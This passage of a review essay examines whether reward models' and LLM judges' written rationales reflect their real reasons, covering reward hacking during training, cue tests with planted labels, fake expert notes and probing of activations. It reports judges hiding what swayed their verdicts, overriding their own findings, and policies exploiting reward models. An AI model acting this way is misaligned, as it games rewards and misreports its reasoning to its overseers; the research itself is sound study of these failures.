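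The reward rose steadily during training with both reward models. Lai and colleagues regularly tested the policies on mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and conversation. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, and its average over eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 before training to 59.1. The policy trained with RRM-32B deteriorated sharply while its reward continued to climb, as happens in reward hacking. The researchers don't state its final average, but the correlations they publish imply about 54.8, close to where it started.

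This is the strongest evidence so far that checking rationales reveals something about a reward model that accuracy does not show. A developer comparing the models on accuracy alone would have had no reason to expect trouble from RRM-32B and might have slightly preferred it, but would have chosen Qwen3-14B after checking the rationales.

But the experiment compares only two reward models, and they differ in much more than their rationales. RRM-32B is more than twice the size of Qwen3-14B and was specially trained as a judge. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy, which could affect how it scores that policy's answers. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI judges in seven languages, examined 12 pairings of a judge with a related model and found that the judge favored the related model's responses in nine. It's unclear whether this relationship would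 help or hurt in training, but either way the policies' training conditions would differ in something other than the reward models' reasons.

Lai and colleagues also don't identify what the second policy learned to exploit. Identifying it would have made the case much stronger. If RRM-32B's rationales had often praised confident headings, for example, and the policy's answers had then filled up with them, the rationales would have revealed that specific flaw in advance.

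Lai and colleagues also make a broader comparison of seven reward models. Fidelity scores on HelpSteer3 have a correlation of 0.95 with how well the resulting policies performed, while accuracy has a correlation of only 0.37. However, six of the seven models are Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B or versions of these that Lai and colleagues trained themselves, and the seventh is RRM-32B. If we recalculate from the published figures without RRM-32B, the correlation for accuracy rises to about 0.81 and the one for fidelity falls to about 0.90. On the other two benchmarks, the correlation for accuracy rises from 0.38 and 0.22 to roughly 0.65 on each. Fidelity still predicts policy performance better on all three benchmarks, but six related models are a small sample, and the claim that accuracy has little predictive value depends on a single outlier.

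One of those six pairs shows the opposite. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B further, rewarding only its verdicts. Its rate of failed reasons on HelpSteer3 rose from 40.0% to 46.9%, yet the policy trained with it averaged 59.4, slightly above the 59.1 for the policy trained with the original model.

General ability could also explain much of the pattern. During training, the policy produces answers unlike those in any benchmark, and a more capable reward model should judge them better. It should also write reasons closer to those of a strong model such as Gemini 3 Pro. The fidelity score would then still help developers choose a reward model, as a measure of general ability, even if the rationales had nothing to do with how the model reaches its verdicts. To rule this out, researchers would need several reward models with the same starting point and accuracy but different rates of failed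 reasons, and more than one training run with each.

### Who decides which reasons are right?

*R-Align* relies largely on Gemini 3 Pro to define the right reasons for a verdict. HelpSteer3 has human comments, and Gemini combined those from three annotators into one reference rationale per pair of responses. It was told to treat the annotators' observations as true. RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference record only which response is better, so Gemini was given that verdict and told to explain it. The reference rationales for these two benchmarks are therefore after-the-fact justifications. If Gemini found no important difference between the responses, it was told to justify the verdict by minor factors such as tone, brevity or formatting.

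Gemini 3 Pro, which also served as the meta-judge, had the lowest rate of failed reasons on every benchmark, at 5.6%, 1.7% and 1.6%. GPT-5 was second on all three, at 11.7%, 3.4% and 6.9%. A model probably tends to agree with reasons it wrote, so Gemini's own rates are weak evidence of its quality, though it may well be the best judge of the group. This bias affects the comparison between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B less because neither is a Gemini model, though one may reason more like Gemini than the other.

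Lai and colleagues checked the meta-judge against people. Human annotators compared 53 of Qwen3-14B's rationales with the reference rationales, and Gemini's decisions agreed well with theirs, scoring an F1 of 0.90 (F1 combines the rates of false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). But if about 60% of the rationales deserved a pass, as Qwen3-14B's overall rate suggests, a meta-judge that passed everything would have scored 0.75. The sample is also small and comes only from HelpSteer3. More importantly, the annotators used the same references, which Gemini had written, so they tested how well it matched rationales to references but not whether the reasons in those references were right.

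An AI checker can also be too strict. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), an AI judge disagreed with the majority of human raters about 42 rationales, and in 33 of those cases the AI rejected a rationale that the majority accepted. When the AI accepted a rationale, the majority nearly always did too (238 times out of 247). That judge had a different task, which was to decide whether a rationale had a real basis. But if Gemini also tends to reject rationales that people would accept, the true rates of Spurious Correctness are lower than reported.

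Both measures can also penalize a valid reason because it is missing from the reference. In the Thatcher example, GPT-5 criticized the weaker response for bringing in Geoffrey Howe when the relevant politician was Douglas Hurd, who did serve in Thatcher's cabinet. One annotator had also pointed out Hurd's correct first name, but the step that built the checklist discarded the remark as extraneous. GPT-5 got no credit for this point but still received full marks, because its other reasons covered the checklist. Under Rationale Consistency, an unlisted reason takes up only one of a model's five places. Spurious Correctness is harsher because a rationale that rests on a valid reason missing from the reference fails entirely.

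A reference can also be wrong about what the user wanted. The request for the Tips advertisements set a "count limit" of 100 without giving a unit. Response A is about 66 words long, so if the user meant words, it stayed within the limit, and the complaint that counted as one of o3's three matches was mistaken.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that different reasoning can justify the same verdict, but consider this a minor problem in practice. They argue that strong models from different companies rarely fail the check, so good judges must be arriving at the same reasons. The low failure rate is some evidence for this, but the models could be agreeing with one another and not with people, as the three AI judges did in the study of legal reasoning.

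*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, by researchers at Alibaba, also casts doubt on whether models' reasons converge with people's. It found that even the best models miss around 60% of what annotators complained about. By Lai and colleagues' measure, Gemini 3 Pro's reasons hold up in about 94% of its correct verdicts. Both papers tested that model on HelpSteer3 data, but the figures don't contradict each other, because Lai and colleagues' measure requires matching the main point of a summary by Gemini, while the Alibaba measure requires matching every separate human complaint. Either figure alone would give a developer a badly skewed impression of how closely the model's reasons resemble people's.

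*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) instead checks rationales without reference reasons. An evaluator reads the question, both responses and the rationale behind a correct verdict, then decides whether the rationale identifies a specific, substantive difference between the responses. Generic praise and appeals to conciseness or formatting fail. A valid reason can pass even if no annotator thought of it. However, the evaluator has to work out for itself whether the stated difference is real, which is hard when the responses are hard to judge.

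Developers who use an AI checker also need a way to check it. In *DUAL RM*, Liang, Wang and colleagues call this the "Matryoshka Doll Problem", after the Russian nesting dolls, because each verifier needs another and the chain keeps leading back to expensive human annotation. They propose judging a reward model's reasoning by its effect on the quality of responses rather than by whether it is correct.

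The easiest check is whether a rationale supports its own verdict. This requires no reference reasons, but it also reveals the least. Mikhailov and colleagues collected human preferences and written reasons for 2,205 pairs of responses and compared them with the output of 12 AI judges. The judges could write rationales that supported their verdicts even when people disagreed with them. Asking for a rationale didn't consistently bring the verdicts closer to human preferences.

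### A good reason may not be the real one

Neither Rationale Consistency nor Spurious Correctness tests faithfulness. A reward model that always picks the response formatted as a list, but gives the correctness of the answer "Canberra" as its reason, would score perfectly on both.

A faithful rationale can fail just as easily. In Lai and colleagues' illustration, the reward model writes that it prefers the sympathetic response for its bullet points, and that may be its actual reason. The remarks o3-mini makes about emoji may also be accurate. Reward models do best on Spurious Correctness when they cite respectable reasons, whether or not they use them.

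So a rate of 59.0% has at least two possible explanations. RRM-32B may often choose responses for bad reasons and report them accurately, which would give the policy something to exploit. Or it may choose for reasons that people would accept, perhaps after working through the problem at length, but summarize them too vaguely to pass the meta-judge's check. The fault would then be mainly in the writing. Editing the responses and asking for new verdicts would help distinguish these explanations. Lai and colleagues conclude that RRM-32B frequently bases its decisions on unreliable heuristics, but this follows only if its rationales are faithful. The failure of the policy trained with RRM-32B is consistent with their conclusion but doesn't establish it.

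*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* calls correct verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the term usually refers to a much more serious problem, in which a model behaves as its developers want during training so that they won't change it, while it has other goals that it will pursue later. A reward model that favors emoji has learned a shortcut that worked on its training data. This requires no hidden goal or strategy, and neither measure provides evidence of one.

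## Do rationales mention what moved the score?

Cue tests plant an influence and check whether the rationale mentions it. They test a model's real reasons more directly than comparisons with reference rationales do. Most published cue tests use LLM judges rather than models trained specifically as reward models. The judges seldom mention the cue, though there are exceptions, including some recent models.

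### Swapping labels between responses

Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave six LLM judges 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions answered in simple terms, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a test of creative writing. Below each pair, the prompt included invented labels that dated one response to 2025 and the other to 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked the judges to choose again. If the dates have no effect, a judge should choose the same response both times.

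In the table, the shift is how many percentage points more often a judge chose the first response when it had the newer date. The other columns give the share of rationales that mention the date.

| Judge | Answers: shift | Answers: date mentioned | Stories: shift | Stories: date mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
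| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 37 | 0% | 71 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

All six judges favored the newer date, and four of them never mentioned it when judging answers. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest shift, on stories, and never mentioned the date.

Rationales from Qwen3-235B and Gemma 3 often mentioned the date when the models judged answers, but the date affected their judgments about as much as it affected those of judges whose rationales didn't mention it. Their rationales mentioned it far less often when they judged stories, so a developer who finds that a judge's rationales disclose an influence on one kind of task can't assume they will on another.

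The other labels gave similar results. All six judges preferred responses attributed to people over those attributed to language models, by up to 45 points, and no judge mentioned this label in more than 2% of its rationales. They also preferred educated authors to uneducated ones. With the education label, Qwen3-235B shifted by 51 points on answers and mentioned the label 76% of the time, but on stories it shifted by 74 points and mentioned the label 13% of the time.

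By contrast, Qwen3-235B mentioned labels for the author's race in 46% of its rationales for answers, although its choices shifted by only three points. A developer who counted mentions would have suspected a racial bias that the choices hardly show, and would have missed Claude 3 Haiku's preference for recent stories.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The Silent Judge* (Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani, 2025), found the same pattern with date and source labels in two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges' rationales almost never mentioned the labels and justified the choices by the content of the responses.

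Preferring the newer answer is sometimes reasonable, since an explanation of genetics from 1950 is probably out of date and nobody told the judges to ignore the labels. The low rates of acknowledgment are still a problem, because a judge with a good reason to use the date could be expected to give that reason.

### The reason came after the verdict

The prompt in the appendix of *The Judge Who Never Admits* asks for the selected response and then a brief reason, so each judge had already chosen a response when it began its reason. Many reward models instead write a critique before scoring. Those critiques might mention the label more often, or the label might influence them without being mentioned. The experiment doesn't show which, because it tested only explanations written after the choice.

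The prompt also told judges to consider correctness and clarity. A judge that took this literally would give a reason about correctness or clarity, whatever else had affected its choice. Its reason would then be incomplete rather than invented, a distinction Zaman and Srivastava drew.

Marioriyad and colleagues describe their shift measure in the text as the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the labels swap, but their tables report the difference between how often the judge picks the first response under each labeling. Some of the published figures are negative, which is possible only for a difference. Suppose that swapping the dates on 100 pairs changes 20 verdicts in favor of the newer response and 12 in favor of the older one. The share of changed verdicts is 32%, but the difference is only 8 points because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The tables therefore show the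 minimum share of verdicts that could have changed. For labels such as gender, where every shift was six points or less, more verdicts could have changed than the tables show.

The acknowledgment rate is an average over all the judgments, including those the labels didn't affect. This doesn't matter when the rate is zero, but it makes the other rates hard to interpret. Qwen3-235B wrote 200 rationales for the dated answers, and 114 of them mention the date. If 32 pairs changed verdict, all 64 of their rationales could be among the 114 that mention the date or among the 86 that don't.

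With education labels, Qwen3-235B's rationales usually disclosed the label's influence when it judged answers, but not when it judged stories. On answers, at least 51 pairs changed verdict, with two rationales each. Only 48 rationales omitted the label, so more than half of those for the changed pairs must mention it. On stories, at least 74 pairs changed verdict but only 26 rationales mentioned the label, so at least 82% of the rationales for the changed pairs omitted it.

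Marioriyad and colleagues also don't explain how they identified mentions. A date such as 1950 is easier to detect than a paraphrased hint, but without a description of the method it is hard to know how far to trust a rate of 5% or 13%.

### Evidence before the verdict

*Faithful or Fabricated?* provides some evidence on whether the order matters. Five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared two summaries of each of 1,000 documents. In most of the experiments, one language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one considered 94 of them ties and the other 92. The researchers labeled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by an older summarization program. They then swapped the labels, and also tried meaningless badges.

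They compared three ways of asking for a verdict. The baseline prompt asked for the verdict and then a short explanation. A structured prompt told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, but its answer format still put the verdict first. In the third, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion with supporting quotations. It could not change the notes afterward, and it had to score the summaries from the notes alone before giving a verdict.

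Under the baseline prompt, Gemma 2 9B split its choices 540 to 460 without labels but chose the first summary all 1,000 times with them. Under Proof-Before-Preference, it declared 937 ties without labels and 925 with them, and split the remaining choices almost evenly. The other four judges followed the same pattern, with somewhat fewer ties in some cases.

Collecting evidence first therefore seems to protect the verdict from labels. However, labels can't easily sway a judge that nearly always declares a tie, and ties were usually the right answer here. A reward model has to rank responses that differ slightly in quality, and this experiment doesn't show that one could do this under the same protocol.

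The explanations changed a good deal when labels appeared, even when the verdict stayed the same. The paper reports an average change of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the paper's formula, that would make the two explanations nearly opposite in meaning. This is hard to believe when both defend the same choice, so the size of the change is uncertain. An automatic measure found wording that leaned toward the label in about 43% of Mistral's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama's, but in at most 10% for the other three judges.

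The researchers interpret these results as rationalization, meaning that the judges adjusted their reasons to fit the labels. One of their own tests complicates this, because Gemma still chose the first summary 800 times out of 1,000 after they swapped the labels. The presence of labels clearly affected Gemma's choices, but it was not simply favoring one label.

### Judges told what their verdicts will cause

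Reasoning models write their reasoning before the verdict, so they avoid the problem of order. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judges label responses as safe or unsafe. One judge was a reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The judges were told that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users. The 1,520 responses stayed the same throughout.

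The judges became somewhat more lenient. The largest change the researchers highlight came from the reasoning model, on borderline responses to prompts from the safety benchmark HarmBench. It labeled 33.1% of these responses unsafe when the judge's prompt mentioned no consequences, and 23.3% when the prompt mentioned that high scores would lead to release. The researchers had expected the prospect of release to make judges stricter.

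The researchers searched the model's reasoning in 4,560 judgments and report no sign that it had considered the consequences. They conclude that inspecting a judge's reasoning can't detect this kind of bias.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points toward leniency across two safety benchmarks, but averaging the detailed results in their appendix for the same benchmarks gives shifts of only 0.3 to 2.6 points. On WildGuard, one of the two benchmarks, the reasoning model became slightly stricter about all four types of response when told about release. It also generated its text with some randomness, so some of its verdicts would have changed anyway. If the consequences affected only a few verdicts in a hundred, even a judge whose rationales mentioned every influence on its verdicts would seldom have mentioned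 the consequences.

The count of zero suggests that the search may not have worked as intended. It looked for phrases such as "my verdict will", but also for common words such as "consequence" and "production". Those words should appear occasionally for unrelated reasons in thousands of discussions of dangerous requests, some of them about chemicals. The researchers also checked the reasoning of only one judge, so the result needs to be repeated with another model and checked by people reading a sample of the text.

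Planted cues can also be unlike the inputs a judge gets in practice. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for unplanted influences on models' decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. One model proposes factors that might matter, and the procedure then checks whether each factor changes the decisions and whether the written reasoning cites it. In seven models, the study found effects of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing, none of which the reasoning gave as grounds for the decision. These models weren't judging responses, but a developer could search for a reward model's unstated preferences in the same way.

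### Newer judges

The six judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits* are old by late-2026 standards, and some of the biases such experiments rely on have faded. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five current judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also sent each original prompt twice to measure how often a judge's verdict changes when the prompt doesn't. If 4% of verdicts change on a repeat and 10% change when a cue is added, they attribute six percentage points to the cue.

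By this measure, swapping the order of the responses changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the current judges, compared with 37 and 21 for two older ones. False claims that most people preferred a response, or that a famous model had written it, had effects too small for the researchers to count as a bias. But the current judges still changed their verdicts when someone rewrote a response in an emotional tone or added an invented citation to the better response. Lukassen and colleagues didn't examine whether the explanations mentioned any of this.

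So the cues that still work are mostly in the response itself, where a judge may be more likely to comment on them. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, found a case where judges did comment. They made a second version of each answer to a set of factual questions, adding source labels and other signs of citation but keeping the content the same. GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time, although it could have declared a tie. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash chose it about half the time.

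When these three judges chose the version with citations, their rationales nearly always used words such as "source" or "citation". When the researchers tested parts of the added material separately, source labels alone had one of the strongest effects, and extra length did not explain the preference. The rationales therefore mentioned something that influenced the choice, which makes this one of the clearest cases of faithful rationales in judges.

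It was also an easy case, because the two versions differed in almost nothing except the citations, so a judge had little else to give as a reason for its choice. In an ordinary pair, where the response with citations is also longer and better organized, a judge might credit its organization instead. The rationales presented the citations as a merit that made the response more verifiable, and a reader who didn't compare the two texts could easily have agreed.

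Telling the judges to ignore citations removed the preference, but Zhao and colleagues found that strict versions of the instruction also produced ties when one answer was better and human annotators agreed. A protocol like Proof-Before-Preference could also produce such ties.

In other cases, a rationale shows that something outside the work influenced the verdict but doesn't explain how. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied judges that check an AI agent's work with tools, such as by running code or querying a database. They added a false note to the prompt saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had got right without it. In one example, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been transferred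 correctly but still failed the agent.

Three AI models classified these errors by comparing each judge's work with and without the note. In 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's, the judge did the same as in the database example: it investigated, stated the right conclusion in its own words, and then gave the note's verdict instead. A reader of the whole record could catch these errors because the verdict contradicts the findings before it. The two open models more often invented evidence or stopped investigating early, which leaves no such contradiction.

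The note sometimes helped. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have been wrong without it, a note pointing to the right verdict corrected the error 30% of the time. Adding a one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews reduced how often the note overturned correct verdicts from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced how often the note corrected wrong ones from 30% to 12%.

### Does writing a critique make a reward model harder to fool?

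Writing a rationale might make the score more reliable by making the model look for errors before deciding, even if the rationale leaves out what moved the score. *Thinking Reward Models Have a Self-Blind Spot*, a 2026 paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, tests this. The researchers trained three reward models on the same data: an ordinary scalar model, a generative model that gave only an answer, and a model that wrote a critique before its score. They then made six superficial edits to a set of responses and scored them again.

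Five of the edits lowered the scores from all three models. The sixth, which made a response sound more confident without improving it, raised scores only from the model that wrote critiques. The increase was 0.20 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.30. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a response from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The effect is modest, but a policy could gain it on every response during training.

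The researchers next asked the critique-writing model whether the response was an attempt to game it. This raised the scores of edited responses by 0.25 and of genuine ones by 0.21, so the check did not help and may have made the scoring slightly worse. A separate 3-billion-parameter classifier, trained on about 1,400 examples, caught 94.6% of the edited responses while wrongly flagging 10% of the genuine ones. Using the reward model's score as a detector caught 0.5% at the same false-alarm rate.

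That comparison favors the classifier because it was trained to recognize this kind of manipulation, while the reward model was trained to score quality. A classifier might miss an edit that wasn't in its training data. Still, the result supports the paper's advice not to rely on a reward model to detect attempts to manipulate it.

The paper also argues that the critique is a justification added after the fact and not the computation that produces the score, but its main result suggests otherwise. The edit didn't raise the score of the answer-only model, which had learned from the same data, so writing the critique was apparently part of how the edit worked. The assured tone may have made the critique wrongly favorable, which then raised the score. With only one model of each kind, though, the difference could also come from chance variation in training.

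The scalar model resisted this edit, but that doesn't make scalar models safe in general. Fein and colleagues found a bias toward overconfident answers among the five they tested.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) appears to point the other way. The study tested small Qwen3 models, which can answer immediately or after reasoning, by swapping the order of the responses, adding false claims about popularity or authorship, inserting irrelevant details, or padding the wrong answer. Averaged over six kinds of cue, the 4-billion-parameter model kept its verdict about 91% of the time with reasoning and 85% without.

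Results vary widely around this average, depending on the type of question. The next table averages the results for the five cues other than padding, which the researchers tested on only two types.

| Type of question | Verdict unchanged, no reasoning | Verdict unchanged, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 95.3% |
| Chat, trick questions | 80.2% | 85.0% |
| Safety | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| Reasoning | 83.2% | 96.1% |

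As with accuracy, reasoning helped most on mathematics and code and made almost no difference on ordinary chat. With labels naming the supposed author, the model was slightly less consistent on both kinds of chat question when it reasoned. The study also did not rerun each prompt unchanged, so part of the improvement may come from generally steadier verdicts rather than resistance to the cues.

These results are compatible with the workshop paper. A cue can most easily change a verdict that was close. Lukassen and colleagues measured this in models that return a probability for each response without writing anything. For most cues, 30% of verdicts changed when the model's confidence was below 60%, and only 3% changed when it was above 90%. If reasoning solves a problem, a close verdict becomes a clear one, and a false claim about popularity no longer matters much. But in the same study, an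 emotional tone, or an invented citation on the better response, changed even confident verdicts. Edits like these alter how good the response looks, and a model that writes a critique may just describe that impression.

The same study compared models that write nothing with judges that explain themselves, and which kind was less biased depended on the cue. Two of the models that write nothing were built on Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the judges. A false claim about what most people preferred changed 26% and 27% of those two models' verdicts, compared with 6% of the judge's. Padding the better response biased all five current judges but only three of the eight models that write nothing. Lukassen and colleagues caution that the two kinds of model also differ in training and in how they return a verdict, so the missing explanation may not be the cause.

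Switching reasoning on and off in a single model avoids that problem. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) did this with three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B, judging the credibility of sources. All four treated misleading numbers much like sound ones, with or without reasoning. A developer choosing a reward model could run the same comparison on both open-ended requests and problems with a known answer, using edits that make a response look better without improving it.

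## Is the verdict settled before the rationale is written?

A reward model reads the request and both responses before it starts writing its rationale. It could settle on a verdict during that reading and then write reasons to fit, which would explain why so many rationales in cue tests leave out the cue. Researchers have examined the internals of models to find out when they settle on an answer, but mostly in general language models answering questions and in LLM judges. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a reward model just before it begins its rationale.

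### Probes and activation edits

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a model from its activations. Suppose a reward model judges 1,000 pairs of responses, writing a critique each time before it picks A or B. An experimenter saves the activations from just before each critique begins, trains a probe on half of the pairs to predict the eventual verdicts, and tests it on the other half. If the probe does well, the activations contained information about the verdict before the model had written anything.

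Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random case with one outcome above a random case with the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A high probe AUC doesn't show that the model had settled on a verdict before writing the critique. If response B contains an obvious error, the early activations may encode it, and the model may then describe the error in the critique and choose A because of what it wrote. The probe would predict the verdict correctly even though the critique helped determine it.

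To find out whether the information matters, researchers edit the activations while the model runs. In the most common edit, called steering, they add a multiple of some direction *w* to the activations *h*:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha w$$

The direction might be the average difference between activations that precede "yes" and those that precede "no", and α sets the strength and sign of the push. If the push changes the answer, the direction can influence the answer. Any large disturbance can disrupt a model's output, so researchers also try pushes of the same size in random directions.

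### Answers that a probe can predict in advance

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) applied both methods to five small models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered yes-or-no questions on four topics, reasoning step by step before each answer. The probes read the activations at the last token before the reasoning began.

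In separate tests on questions the models had answered correctly, the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or with a slightly altered version that implied the wrong answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Question | AUC of early probe | Answer changed, reasoning removed | Answer changed, misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
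| Is the behavior acceptable? | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Is the sports sentence plausible? | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Does the conclusion follow logically? | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On the anachronism questions, the probes predicted the models' answers almost perfectly, including the wrong ones. The smallest Gemma model was right only 77% of the time, so a probe that had merely learned which sentences contain anachronisms would have scored much lower than 0.997.

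Yet these answers were the easiest to overturn. When given misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models form an answer early but hold it "defeasibly", meaning later text can override it. For a reward model, this would mean an early verdict predicts the final one mainly because the critique usually agrees with it.

The logic questions are harder to interpret. The early probes did worst there, which suggests that the models worked out the answer while writing. But removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of the answers, so the models often didn't need it. They may have computed the answer later without writing it out, or in a form that a simple probe can't detect. Each of these percentages is based on only 50 questions.

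Steering along the probe's direction changed answers more often than steering in random directions, especially in the larger models. Cox and colleagues then had GPT-5-mini classify the reasoning in cases where steering had produced a wrong answer. Some models invented facts. For example, one wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated the facts correctly but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. One wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

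These results don't prove that the models were justifying an early decision. In a random sample of 200 of these texts that the researchers reclassified, the original labels marked 108 as having both faults. This combination became more common as the push grew stronger, so many of the changes may reflect generally damaged reasoning. The researchers also kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, which may have directly made the word "yes" more likely. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether they edited an early decision.

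### Predicting who will follow a hint

A probe can also predict whether a hint will change a model's answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, science, common sense and algebra. They added a hint pointing to one option: an expert's opinion, a metadata tag, or an earlier answer presented as the model's own. They call it motivated reasoning when a model switches to the hinted option and justifies it without acknowledging the hint.

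Before the models wrote anything, probes distinguished the cases that would end in motivated reasoning from the rest with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. Even at 0.82, a probe would misrank nearly one in five pairs made up of one case from each group. The models were already leaning toward the hint, but the outcome was much less predictable than in the anachronism questions.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also compared probes with GPT-5-nano, which read the complete reasoning and judged whether the hint had changed the answer. The early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, and probes that read the activations after the reasoning did better. But the researchers trained the probes on many labeled examples of this exact task. GPT-5-nano is also a small model, and a stronger one might find more in the text.

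One of their measurements suggests that the influence doesn't have to come early. When Qwen answered general-knowledge questions with an expert's hint, a probe could identify the option the expert had recommended 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning. The probe's accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing by the middle of the reasoning, then rose to 95% near the end. The model may have returned to the hint just before answering. A reward model could similarly write a balanced critique before settling on a verdict, then choose one based on the responses' length.

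But other probes could often recover the hinted option even when the model didn't follow it, so the rise near the end doesn't prove that the hint decided the answer.

### How far this carries over to reward models

Most of these questions are one or two sentences long, whereas a reward model may have to compare two pages of text. The closest match to a reward model's task is probably deciding whether something is acceptable, since reward models also judge safety. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examines how four reasoning models decide whether to comply with a request. Between 70% and 97% of prompts got the same outcome with thinking as without it. When thinking changed the outcome, it mostly made a model more or less willing to comply in general, and no model consistently improved at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones.

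The researchers conclude that the thinking here is largely post-hoc rationalization. That is plausible, but many requests are clearly harmful or clearly harmless, and a model that thought carefully would reach the same answer on those anyway.

Newer reward models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, so results for reasoning models may be a better guide to them than results for ordinary models. Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The early probes were considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering hardly changed the answers on any task. The researchers suggest that reasoning models rely more on what they write. Another possible explanation is that this kind of steering doesn't work well on them.

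### What judges' activations contain

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026), the largest study of judges, examines whether a judge that gives the wrong verdict has the information to give the right one. It tested 50 open judges on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse response looks better on the surface. The judges' verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while probes trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%.

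That comparison makes the probes look better than they are, because always picking the shorter response would score 79.9% on this set. When the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. So the activations contained some information about quality that the verdicts didn't reflect. The probes' advantage nearly disappeared on JudgeBench, where length doesn't predict the correct answer, and on two sets where judges scored one response at a time against a rubric.

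Mukherjee and Sitaram carefully separate three claims:

- the information can be decoded from the activations;
- editing the activations changes the verdict;
- the judge used that information to reach its verdict.

Their probes show that human preferences can be decoded from the judges' activations. To support the claim about influence, they edited the activations of 41 judges, for instance by copying in activations from a run with the two responses in the opposite order, and this changed verdicts. They don't claim to have shown that the judges used the information the probes found. A judge might choose A only for its length, even if its activations indicate that B follows the instructions better and editing them could change its verdict to B.

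Mukherjee and Sitaram's study doesn't establish whether the verdict is settled before the rationale is written. They found that edits could change the verdict starting about 58% of the way through the network, while the verdict became readable only at about 91%. These figures describe positions in the layers that produce a single word, not progress through a written argument, and the main experiments read verdicts rather than rationales. The probes also predicted human preferences, whereas a test of early commitment would have to predict the judge's eventual choice. An appendix table lists a "CoT pre-commit" fraction of about 0.80, but with no explanation of how the researchers measured it.

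*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing how a bias takes effect. The researchers had seven judges score answers from 1 to 10, then added irrelevant details, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. In Llama-3.1-8B, negative notes like this lowered the score by 1.56 points on average. In three open judges, the researchers identified a direction in the activations for each kind of bias. Pushing the activations of an unaltered answer along the direction for negative notes lowered its score, and pushing the other way largely restored the score of an answer with a negative note. Pushes of equal size in random directions had less than about a tenth of the effect.

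The judges normally gave their scores without any reasoning, so this kind of bias can take effect without a written argument. The general pattern of penalties persisted when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning. A judge could therefore mark an answer down because of the note, then write a critique about the answer's clarity. Xu and colleagues claim only that their directions are sufficient to change scores, not that judges normally use them.

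### Probes of judges that write reasons

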